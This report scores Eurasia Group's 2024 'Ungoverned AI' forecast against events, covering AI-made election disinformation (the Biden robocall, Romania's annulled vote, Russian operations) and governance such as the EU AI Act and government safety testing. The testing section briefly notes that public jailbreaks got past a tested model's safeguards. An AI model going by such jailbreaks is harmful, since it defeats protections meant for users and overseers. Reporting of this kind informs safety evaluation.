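# Eurasia Group's 2024 forecast of "Ungoverned AI" and how it turned out

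## What did Eurasia Group forecast, and how can it be checked?

Eurasia Group is a political risk consultancy based in New York that advises investors and companies on how politics may affect their business. Every January it publishes Top Risks, a ranked list of the ten political dangers it considers most important for the coming year. Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the firm and is its president, wrote the 2024 edition with Cliff Kupchan, its chairman. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2024* (2024), published on 8 January, ranked "Ungoverned AI" fourth, behind election-year divisions in the United States, the war in the Middle East and the war in Ukraine.

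In a firm-sounding, one-sentence summary for the press, Eurasia Group (2024) predicted that technology would outstrip AI governance in 2024, regulation would falter, technology companies would remain largely unconstrained, and far more powerful models would spread beyond the control of governments. The full chapter has fewer than a thousand words but contains many separate predictions. Some are easy to check, while others are so loose that two careful readers could disagree about whether they came true.

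### A ranking without probabilities

Bremmer said in Big Think's *The 10 biggest world threats of 2023, ranked* that the firm orders risks by "impact, imminence, and likelihood". He named the same three factors in January 2026, as AlterNet reported. He did not say in either account how much each factor weighs. A risk that is nearly certain but minor could therefore rank fourth, as could one that is unlikely but catastrophic, so the rank can't be converted into a probability. The chapter has no percentages, and Bremmer and Kupchan did not state in advance what evidence would show them wrong.

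In Big Think's *10 biggest world threats of 2024, ranked*, Bremmer said that one reason for publishing the list is so that the public can later "hold us accountable". A week before the 2024 edition appeared, he graded the 2023 list himself in *Hold us accountable*. He wrote that the biggest miss was energy, because the firm had expected oil to pass $100 a barrel by the end of 2023 and the price peaked just under $95. He thought the firm had been furthest ahead of the curve on AI, which was third on the list under the title "Weapons of Mass Disruption", because political leaders everywhere had since begun to worry about the technology. The oil forecast could be proved wrong because it specified a price and a date. Bremmer graded the AI forecast largely on how much attention the subject had since attracted, which is a much easier test to pass than whether the predicted harm occurred.

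The reviews at the end of 2024 were no stricter. *A look back at the Top Risks of 2024*, published by GZERO Media, which Eurasia Group owns, gives a two-sentence verdict on the AI chapter, with no criteria. In a video of the same name, Bremmer (2024) discussed only the top three risks.

Research on forecasting suggests that forecasts lose information when they leave out numerical probabilities. Between 2011 and 2015, the Good Judgment Project, a team competing in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, asked volunteers to put percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 of these forecasts into a few broad categories, like those expressed by everyday phrases of likelihood, and found that the forecasts consistently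 became less accurate. They also describe how, in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the odds of success for the Bay of Pigs invasion at about 30 percent but wrote "a fair chance" in their report, which President Kennedy took to mean that the odds were good.

Bremmer and Kupchan usually write that something "will" happen, and readers can't tell from the text whether that means a 70 percent or a 95 percent chance. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, so lower scores are better. A failed prediction scores 0.49 if "will" means 70 percent and 0.90 if it means 95 percent.

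### AI governance in January 2024

The chapter opens with the achievements of 2023. In July, seven companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety at the White House, which are public pledges that no law enforces. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, followed in September. According to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to protect unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that give a model its abilities. They also promised to develop watermarks or similar ways to tell users that content is AI-made,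 and to publish what their systems can and cannot do. The White House called the pledges a bridge to government action.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023. Two days later the UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI carries serious risks and that governments need to work on them together. In December the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on the AI Act, which eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* dates to the 9th. The deal still needed a final text and translations, and the law was expected to apply from 2026, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act*. So when Bremmer and Kupchan predicted that companies would stay largely unconstrained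 in 2024, it was already clear that the AI Act, the broadest of the new laws, would mostly take effect later.

The last item on their list was a United Nations advisory body on AI, and Bremmer, one of the forecasters, was a member. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists him beside government officials, academics and executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The chapter mentions his membership in a parenthesis. He later served as a rapporteur for the body, as GZERO Media's *The UN unveils plan for AI* disclosed. His work on the body gave him a close view of how governments and companies were negotiating. It also meant that he was helping to design remedies for the gap he was forecasting.

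Eurasia Group was also worried about the 2024 elections. Its report's AI chapter puts the number of people going to the polls at four billion, but the overview puts it at one-third of the global population, or about 2.7 billion. The larger figure probably counts everyone living in a country with an election, including children. By either figure, 2024 was an exceptional year for elections. Others had the same worry as Eurasia Group. Two days after its report, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years. Misinformation is any false content, and disinformation is false content that someone spreads to deceive. IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-Term Risks* reports that the ranking came from a September 2023 survey of 1,490 experts. The survey measures how worried the experts were,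 and adds little evidence that the danger would materialise.

### Four causes and two dangers

Eurasia Group's argument centres on the governance gap, the difference between what AI can do and what laws, agreements and institutions constrain. The group gives four reasons for expecting this gap to widen in 2024.

The first is politics. Governments disagree with one another, and companies resist whatever would constrain their business models, so they agree only on the little that all of them can accept. Bremmer and Kupchan drew three predictions from this. Testing of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications, would be "scattershot". There would be no agreement on how to treat "open source" AI, which here means open-weight models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models, whereas closed models stay on a company's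 own servers. No rule would require companies to assess a tool's effects on a population before releasing it. Bremmer and Kupchan thought a scientific panel on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, would be a useful but slow first step.

The forecast's next point is inertia. Leaders have limited attention, and once AI stops being "the current thing" they will turn back to wars and the economy, especially where regulating AI demands hard trade-offs. It would then take a major crisis to bring their attention back to AI.

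The third cause is defection. Existing pledges are not binding, and as AI becomes more profitable and more useful to states, there is more to gain from breaking a pledge or never making one. Bremmer told Big Think that companies are happy to take part in governance until it affects shareholder value.

Technological speed is the last of the four and, according to Bremmer, the most important. "Ungoverned AI" says AI capabilities double roughly every six months. That is three times as fast as Moore's law, the long-standing pattern in which the number of transistors on a chip doubles, by Bremmer's figure, every 18 months. Over three years, doubling every 18 months multiplies a quantity by 4, while doubling every six months multiplies it by 64. As an example of this pace, Eurasia Group expected GPT-5, OpenAI's next large language model, to arrive in 2024 and be obsolete within months.

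Politics, inertia and defection are reasons why governance would be weak, and speed is a reason why even decent governance would fall behind. Inertia and speed are somewhat hard to reconcile, because a technology that startles the public every few months seems unlikely to be neglected. Bremmer would presumably answer that wars and a US election draw more attention.

Eurasia Group went on from the four causes to argue that AI was already "well beyond plausible containment", so governing it depended less on regulating the technology than on understanding the business models behind it and constraining the incentives that push it in dangerous directions: profit, rivalry between states and human ingenuity. Eurasia Group saw no mechanism that would come close to doing this. It compared the likely result to social media, which grew up largely without rules, but thought AI had more potential for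 harm. One year's events can hardly confirm or refute this diagnosis, but it affects how the forecast is scored. If only a change in incentives counts as governing AI, a government could have passed a strict testing law in 2024 and Eurasia Group could still have said, consistently, that AI remained ungoverned.

Eurasia Group singled out two dangers for 2024. One was disinformation made with generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Eurasia Group predicted that domestic and foreign actors, "notably Russia", would use it to influence campaigns, deepen divisions, undermine trust in democracy and sow political chaos "on an unprecedented scale". Combatants and their backers would also use it in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. Eurasia Group cited fake stories about President Zelensky of Ukraine. It said Kremlin propagandists had spread them with generative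 AI and Republican lawmakers had then repeated them as grounds for refusing aid. It conceded that much of the false material about the wars so far had been produced without AI.

Eurasia Group also warned that AI would proliferate. The United States and China had dominated AI until then, but the firm expected that in 2024 new countries and companies would be able to develop or acquire breakthrough capabilities, including state-backed language models and tools for intelligence and national security. It said open-source AI would make it easier for rogue actors to develop and use new weapons, and would raise the risk of accidents. Bremmer, who calls himself an AI optimist, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments can limit.

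### The claims, one by one

Broken into pieces, the chapter yields ten claims that someone could set against events.

| Claim for 2024 | Part of the argument | What a checker can look for | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of foundation models stays scattershot | Politics | Common tests that the law requires before release | How much order would end the "scattershot" |
| No agreement on open versus closed models | Politics | A shared rule for open-weight models | Who has to agree |
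| No required impact assessment before release | Politics | A legal duty in force during the year | Whether a law that passes in 2024 but applies later counts |
| Government attention to AI fades | Inertia | Laws, budgets, summits, new institutions | How to measure attention |
| Governments and companies defect from pledges | Defection | Broken promises; refusals to sign | When, and how many |
| Capabilities double about every six months | Speed | A measured trend over the year | Which capability, in what unit |
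| OpenAI releases GPT-5 | Speed | The release date | Almost nothing |
| Actors, notably Russia, use generative AI to manipulate elections "on an unprecedented scale" | Disinformation | Documented cases, their reach and their effect | Whether attempts suffice |
| New countries and companies gain advanced AI | Proliferation | Strong models from newcomers | What counts as a "breakthrough" |
| Open-source AI helps rogue actors towards weapons | Proliferation | Real cases, or tests of how much a model helps | Whether a greater ability counts without an attack |

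The three claims under politics all predict that something will not happen, and such predictions are easy to make. Governments seldom finish an international agreement on a new technology within twelve months, so a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have predicted with some confidence that they would not finish one in 2024. The GPT-5 claim, by contrast, names a product and a deadline, which leaves hardly any room to argue afterwards about whether it came true.

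### Where the wording gets in the way

Near the end of the chapter, Bremmer and Kupchan wrote that AI "may or may not have a disruptive impact on markets or geopolitics this year", but that sooner or later it would. On its own, this sentence is consistent with anything that could have happened in 2024, and its second half has no deadline. It is also hard to reconcile with the forecast of political chaos on an unprecedented scale, because chaos in several large democracies would surely disrupt geopolitics.

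The two passages can be read as consistent. Eurasia Group firmly predicted that people would use generative AI to try to sow chaos in elections, but left open whether chaos would follow. On this reading, many attempts would make the forecast correct even if they all failed. This is probably the fairest reading, although few readers who saw the risk ranked fourth in the world would have thought Eurasia Group was undecided about its effects.

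Eurasia Group also made a claim that is harder to check: that a crisis in global democracy was more likely to come from "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation" than from any other factor. The phrase combines two different things. AI-created disinformation is content produced by a model, such as a deepfake in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. Algorithm-driven disinformation is content that a social media platform's ranking software shows to people, whoever made it. This includes cheap fakes, which are misleading media made without AI, for instance by slowing down or mislabeling real footage, once a feed recommends them. If Eurasia Group meant disinformation that is both AI-created and algorithm-driven, the claim covers only the AI-made content that feeds promote. If either is enough, it covers most of the false material on social media and could come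 true even if generative AI changed nothing. The claim also compares likelihoods, so a year without a democratic crisis would not test it.

Much of the disagreement over forecasts like this one arises because some readers score the direction of change, others its size, and others its timing. The forecast of a six-month doubling was right about direction if models improved, about size if they improved about fourfold in a year, and about timing if this happened in 2024 rather than before or after. A forecast can be right about direction but wrong about size and timing. For the GPT-5 forecast, the verdict depends almost entirely on timing.

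The election claim could be right about direction but wrong about size. It was almost certain to be right about direction, because easy-to-use generative AI had reached the general public only in late 2022, and earlier years of big elections had set little precedent to exceed. Size is more worth debating, including how much AI-made material there was compared with the ordinary kind, how many people saw it, and whether it changed what any of them believed or how they voted.

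## Did AI-made disinformation disrupt the 2024 elections?

AI-made disinformation mostly did not disrupt the 2024 elections. People used generative AI in most countries that held national elections that year, and Russia used it a good deal, but nobody has shown that AI-made material changed a national result. Romania comes closest to what Eurasia Group described. Its Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election partly over the use of AI, although the published evidence is mainly about TikTok and money.

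### Counting the incidents

The widest count comes from *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), a report by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research organization based in Switzerland. It covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and counts 215 incidents of generative AI use, in 80 percent of those countries. Candidates and parties produced 25 percent of the incidents, foreign actors produced 20 percent, and 46 percent had no known source.

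Eighty percent of the 50 countries is 40, so the affected countries averaged a little over five incidents each. That is very few for a technology that many people expected to flood the campaigns. But a picture that hardly anyone saw and a video that reached millions each count as one incident. The share produced by foreign actors is also uncertain. They produced about 43 of the incidents, but about 99 others have no known source, so the foreign share could be anywhere from 20 to 66 percent.

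In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that WIRED had collected from elections in 2024 and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters, and Venezuelan journalists presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that for each of the 39 deceptive cases, hiring a voice actor, video editor or Photoshop expert to make something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

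IPIE classed 69 percent of its incidents as harmful, while Kapoor and Narayanan found that half of theirs weren't deceptive. The two figures measure different things. IPIE (2025) used media reports and counted an incident as harmful if it was "portrayed as having a harmful role in the election". Kapoor and Narayanan judged intent. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong information about voting does harm even if nobody meant to deceive. A parody can also do harm. In July 2024 Elon Musk shared a fake advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire", without mentioning that its maker had posted it as a joke. If both figures applied to one list, at least 19 percent of the cases would have to be harmful but not deceptive, which is quite plausible. Journalists probably also report harmful uses more readily than dull ones, which would push IPIE's figure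 up.

Fakes made without AI far outnumbered those made with it. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a count by the News Literacy Project, an American education charity, which found that cheap fakes appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the US election. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Euronews (2024) reported that disinformation about the European Union reached a record in the month before the European Parliament election in June, but that record covers false content of every kind.

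Nick Clegg, president of global affairs at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported an even smaller share in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections*. He wrote that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low number because it runs the platforms and builds generative AI. The figure also covers only what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognize as AI-made. Clegg added that Meta's own image generator had refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the main candidates and President Biden in the month before the US election, so there was plenty of demand for such images, whatever their intended use.

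The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, has less at stake. In January 2025 its researcher Samuel Stockwell told a parliamentary committee, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, that the institute had studied the 2024 UK, European and US elections and found no conclusive evidence that AI-made falsehoods meaningfully affected any result. He explained that there was little such material compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. In the British campaign, networks linked to the Russian state posted xenophobic AI images on Facebook, and domestic users made deepfakes of politicians to troll their opponents.

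### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known fake of 2024 was a robocall that imitated President Biden's voice. On 21 January, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, it told thousands of likely Democratic voters to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included the word "malarkey" because Biden is known for it. The FCC, the US communications regulator, fined Kramer. According to its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), an acquaintance of his made the recording in a day with ElevenLabs software and received $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls in one evening, so the fake voice cost less than two cents a call.

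Most of the work behind the robocall did not involve AI. Kramer supplied a list of likely Democratic voters, hired the calling firm and chose a false caller ID. The number belonged to Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Fortune (2024) reported that she was helping to run Biden's write-in campaign. Kramer told investigators that people are more likely to answer a call from their own state. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message. The FCC fined Kramer for the false caller ID, which would have been illegal even if a person had recorded the message.

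The fine was $6 million. An FCC lawyer told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that the agency had charged $1,000 for each of 3,000 calls and doubled the total because the conduct was so egregious. Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR (2024). But in June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, as the Associated Press's Holly Ramer reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer had admitted sending the calls but said the aim was to warn people about AI.

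Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate. Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the call, but the number is probably small, since listeners had to believe that the president was asking them not to vote. The authorities identified the person responsible within weeks, though a foreign intelligence service would have been much harder to identify and impossible to fine.

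### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, a far-right, pro-Russian independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had polled very badly and had not taken part in the television debates. DW's *Did TikTok influence Romania's presidential election?* (2024) attributes the result mainly to TikTok, which about 9 million of Romania's 19 million people use. Coordinated accounts, the app's recommendation algorithm and paid advertising promoted Georgescu's videos. TikTok replied that it had found no sign of covert interference, though it had removed tens of thousands of fake accounts before the vote.

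On 4 December the Romanian authorities declassified notes by the country's intelligence services and interior ministry. Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election on its own initiative. The radio journalist Galina Dobrescu (2025) summarizes the ruling for a European legal bulletin in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The Court objected to the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence", but its more specific findings were that one candidate had benefited from the misuse of platform algorithms and from campaign material without the labels that Romanian law requires, and had declared a campaign budget of zero. Dobrescu mentions no AI-made video, picture or recording among the findings. The judges may have been referring partly to the software that picks videos for a TikTok feed, which is itself a form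 of AI.

In a briefing on AI and elections, the Canadian research consortium IVADO (2025) wrote that, according to Romania's foreign intelligence service, Russia had spread AI-generated content through a large network of channels and AI-generated accounts. This account is second-hand and includes no count or example. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, said that Russia had waged a large-scale hybrid campaign around Romania's 2024 presidential election through bots and trolls. Romania Insider's *Romania's cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) quotes him describing "an inflation of messages online created with artificial intelligence" and four companies with clear links to Russia. These statements considerably strengthen the case that Russia interfered, but they don't show how much of the material was AI-made or how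 many votes it changed.

The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded that a court may cancel an election only in certain circumstances and with multiple conditions and safeguards, according to the Council of Europe's *Conditions and legal standards that could permit a constitutional court to invalidate* (2025). The commission deliberately did not examine the facts of the Romanian case, so its report neither supports nor undermines the Court's findings about AI.

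How well Romania fits the forecast depends on how one reads the phrase "AI-created and algorithm-driven disinformation". The algorithm-driven part is well documented, but Georgescu's own clips, some of which showed him doing judo or riding a horse, did not need generative AI to reach millions of views. If algorithmic promotion is enough, Eurasia Group foresaw something important, because an EU member state had to annul a national election. The case remains unproven if the disinformation must also be AI-made.

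### What Russia did with AI

Eurasia Group was right to single out Russia. Six weeks before the US election, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) reported that Russia had generated more AI content about the election than any other foreign actor, in text, images, audio and video. Iran had used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles. But in ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024), the intelligence agencies judged that AI was helping to "improve and accelerate" parts of these operations but had not revolutionized them. An official told reporters that information operations were the threat and AI was "an enabler" (Connecticut Public, 2024).

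Some of Russia's most prominent fakes relied on older methods. In one video, a woman claimed that Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run accident. US intelligence concluded that Russian influence actors had staged it. Kapoor and Narayanan found that WIRED's database had wrongly listed a video with a hired actor as AI-made. Days before the vote, two more videos appeared to show election fraud in Pennsylvania and Georgia. They drew hundreds of thousands of views on X, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud*. In a joint statement with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, ODNI (2024) said Russian influence actors had "manufactured" the Georgia video, which could mean that it was either staged or AI-generated.

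Technology companies saw much the same pattern. Microsoft (2024) reported in October that Russian operatives were still making AI-enhanced deepfakes of Harris, including one that accused her of poaching in Zambia. But The Decoder reported that Microsoft's analysts had also seen many groups try AI and then go back to simple edits and false captions. The analysts' explanation, quoted by The Record, was that fake news stories carrying a real outlet's logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video they had assessed. James Rubin, who led the State Department's work against foreign propaganda, likewise said in Bloomberg's *Russia Smeared Kamala Harris With Deepfake Video, Microsoft Says* (2024) that the main factor in Russian efforts in Europe was "old-fashioned media".

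OpenAI could observe some operations directly because the people running them were using its models. By October 2024 it had shut down four networks that produced at least some election content. One was Iranian, one consisted of accounts in Rwanda, one belonged to an Israeli company, and one was mostly concerned with Azerbaijan. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) places all four in the second-lowest of six categories for how far an influence operation spreads, and most of their posts drew few or no likes, shares or comments. The deceptive activity in the report that reached the most people was a hoax post on X that pretended to expose a Russian "troll" run by a chatbot. OpenAI, like Meta, has reasons to play down misuse, and it can't see what people do with other companies' models or with open-weight ones.

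Eurasia Group correctly predicted attempts to disrupt the 2024 elections with AI-made disinformation, and Russia's part in them. Its forecast of political chaos on an unprecedented scale was much less accurate.

### Why the effects were small

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study media and misinformation, offer the fullest explanation in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025). They argue that three things have to happen for AI to swing an election by producing more misinformation. AI must add more false content than reliable content, people must see the false content, and it must persuade them. Simon and Altay grant the first condition for the sake of argument but think the other two usually aren't met.

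Voters' limited attention is the main constraint on AI-made disinformation. A model can write a million posts overnight, but voters have no more time to read them, and during a campaign they already receive more messages than they can take in. Most people get their political news from a few sources they trust, so a fake from an unknown account starts at a disadvantage.

Demand for misinformation matters too. People who consume a lot of it tend to look for it because it suits what they already believe. They could find plenty online before generative AI existed, and a crude fake is enough for a viewer who wants it to be true. More supply would change little unless some of this demand had gone unmet. In *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, a report by the US public broadcaster NPR published by WBHM, a trader in Jaipur said he enjoyed the AI memes mocking the Indian opposition leader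 Rahul Gandhi but had already decided how to vote.

Even messages that reach people rarely change their vote. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in US general elections, which found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on people's choice of candidate. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effects on turnout were detectable but small. If professionals with that much reach have so little effect on voters, an anonymous deepfake probably can't do much better.

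This evidence is strongest for contests like a US presidential election, in which voters know the candidates and have heard from both sides many times. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could matter more where few other messages circulate, and Kapoor and Narayanan think their argument about demand applies best to close, polarized races. The general explanation for small effects is therefore weakest for Romania, the one country where the effect may have been large. Many voters in the first round had no settled view of Georgescu, and an outsider who suddenly fills their feeds can gain far more support than a nominee they have known for years.

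### What the counts could miss

Deepfake databases contain only what somebody noticed. Zeve Sanderson, who studies digital media and politics at New York University, said in the same NPR report that researchers still lacked a rigorous picture of who had used generative AI at scale, and for what. Later work suggests that undisclosed use was much more common than the incident counts imply. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from a dataset of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. The software flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images. The researchers checked 505 posts with flagged images by hand and found no label disclosing AI use on any of them.

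The image figure is unreliable. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested their image detector on 340 pictures, half of which an earlier study had labeled as AI-made. False alarms made up 5.2 percent of the whole set, or about 18 pictures. All of them were among the 170 labeled as not AI-made, so the detector was wrong about roughly one in ten of those. At that rate, a collection with no AI images would produce more flags than the researchers found. The text detector has a better record in independent tests, but it detects any campaign writing done with AI help, most of which is presumably no more deceptive than what a speechwriter produces.

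In races for the US House and the state legislatures, detected AI use rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 but not from 2023 to 2024. Only mayoral races showed a significant rise in 2024, the year of the forecast. Campaigns seem to have taken up the technology in earnest after the elections that Eurasia Group was worried about. By the 2026 campaign, according to a count that Gueorguieva and colleagues cite, nearly $80 million had been spent on broadcasting advertisements made with AI.

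A focus on deception may also miss how AI propaganda works. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research by Daepp and colleagues on "soft fakes", in which the use of AI is obvious and intentional, and "deep roasts", which mock an opponent. In Indonesia, the party Golkar used AI to show the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Cartoon avatars softened the image of Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, who won the presidency. The cartoons may have helped him even though nobody took them for real footage, and a test for deceptive intent would classify them as harmless.

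Some of the harm would not appear in vote counts. Stockwell found British users who could no longer tell whether election material was real. People made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which could discourage women from standing for office. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, doubted that AI had changed the outcome of the US election but thought it had affected people's thinking. He described a general pollution after which "people just started to give up". Warnings about AI, including forecasts of AI-driven chaos, can do similar harm. One British candidate received online abuse because people wrongly believed he was AI-generated, and Stockwell blames exaggerated talk of AI threats for creating the conditions for such rumors.

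The strongest objection to taking comfort from 2024 is that the fakes that year were mostly fixed recordings, pictures and posts, whereas a chatbot can answer each voter's doubts in turn. Simon and Altay accept that such conversations work, and in experiments chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories and concerns about the HPV vaccine. Outside an experiment, however, someone has to get the voter to start talking. Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 research Simon and Altay cite, found that AI could match human persuaders person for person when participants had to pay attention, but that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale.

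That obstacle shrinks if voters bring their political questions to a chatbot themselves. In the 2024 survey that Simon and Altay use, only 7 percent of people used generative AI for political news. It is also unclear whether chatbots can persuade people of falsehoods as effectively as they can correct them, because they seem to persuade largely through facts and specific counterarguments. In one study, a chatbot weakened belief in false conspiracies but not in real ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra program. A chatbot can still select true facts that favor a dubious conclusion. The 2024 elections provided little evidence about how chatbots influence voters who consult them.

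### Eurasia Group's own verdict

In December 2024 GZERO Media, the firm's media arm, concluded that AI had distorted politics "in places like Romania, South Korea, and Pakistan", but that the technologies "remain in their infancy" and that far greater disruptions were surely to come. Willis Sparks, who wrote the review, had contributed to the Top Risks reports for 20 years.

Sparks gave no example from any of the three countries, so there is no stated case to check for South Korea. Romania belongs on the list, with the reservations above. The plainest distortion in Pakistan's election had nothing to do with AI. Former prime minister Imran Khan was in prison and barred from running, and independents linked to his party won the most seats but could not form a government, Euronews reported. Meta said AI content made up less than 1 percent of fact-checked misinformation across a group of elections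 that included Pakistan's.

The January forecast that AI was ready to sow chaos on an unprecedented scale within the year is hard to reconcile with the December explanation that it had not done so because it was still in its "infancy". Bremmer's year-end video did not mention AI, but in it he told GZERO Media's viewers that the US election "did go off without a hitch".

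## Did AI governance fall behind in 2024?

Eurasia Group's forecast was more accurate about regulation than about elections. At the end of 2024, no American or European authority could yet block a powerful general-purpose model for failing a safety test, but governments had done more about AI that year than in any earlier one. *Ungoverned AI* (2024) gave three political causes for governance falling behind: politics, inertia and defection. Politics worked much as described, inertia mostly did not, and the evidence for defection is weak.

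### New laws, later dates

The year's biggest achievement was the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August. The European Commission's *AI Act enters into force* (2024) sets out its four risk tiers. The Act places no duties on most systems, such as spam filters. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to a machine. High-risk systems, such as recruitment software, must meet requirements on data quality, risk reduction and human oversight. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring.

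The AI Act did not constrain anyone in 2024. BIPT's *Application of the AI Act* gives the original timetable, under which the bans applied from February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025, and the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 or August 2027.

In September the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU signed on the first day, but the treaty needed five ratifications to take effect and did not get them that year. The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions by consensus, one led by the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and one led by China on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. It also adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which governments agreed to set up a scientific panel and a regular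 dialogue on AI. None of these UN texts is binding, which is probably a large part of why the two rivals could each get a resolution adopted without opposition. Bremmer and Kupchan had predicted this kind of lowest-common-denominator agreement.

The US Congress passed no general AI law. California came closer with SB 1047, which would have required safety measures, such as pre-release risk assessments, for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2025* (2025) called it the most significant legislative attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of their use. The veto fits Eurasia Group's explanation well, since company resistance was part of it. But the legislature had passed the bill, and a different governor might have signed it.

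### Tests that companies could refuse

Eurasia Group predicted a "scattershot" approach to testing foundation models. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

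The institute and its British counterpart jointly tested two models before the end of the year. The first, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out in October. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, hacking, software development and the model's safeguards against misuse. In most cases, publicly available jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards) worked against the version the US institute tested. The institutes gave Anthropic their findings before the release but had no power to delay it.

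The second was OpenAI's o1, released in December, and this time the institutes did not report on safeguards. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, o1 solved 45 percent of the US institute's 40 hacking challenges, while the best of four comparison models solved 35 percent. But o1 solved only 36 percent of the British institute's "apprentice" level hacking tasks, while the best comparison model solved 46 percent.

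The British scores also changed between the two reports, even though the four comparison models were the same. The best of the four solved 36 percent of the apprentice tasks in the Sonnet test and 46 percent a month later, in December. The testers had presumably changed their setup, and NIST warned that the findings were preliminary and that small differences could be noise. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, called the science "too nascent" to certify any system as safe.

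"Scattershot" is therefore a fair description. The US arrangement covered two companies and had no legal backing, and the areas tested varied. But the two institutes were becoming more organized. In October and November they worked with Singapore's institute on a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta had already released. NIST said the aim was to learn how to run tests together rather than to produce new results. Eurasia Group was right about the state of testing in 2024, though little in its wording suggested that governments would make this much progress.

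### Open-weight models and impact assessments

Governments did not adopt the kind of shared rule for open-weight models that Eurasia Group had in mind, though they arguably agreed tacitly to leave the models alone. In July, the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the models' risks but not restrict them for now. The EU's AI Act exempts most open-source models, but not the most capable ones, from some paperwork. By January 2025, Eurasia Group saw "little appetite" anywhere for controlling open models.

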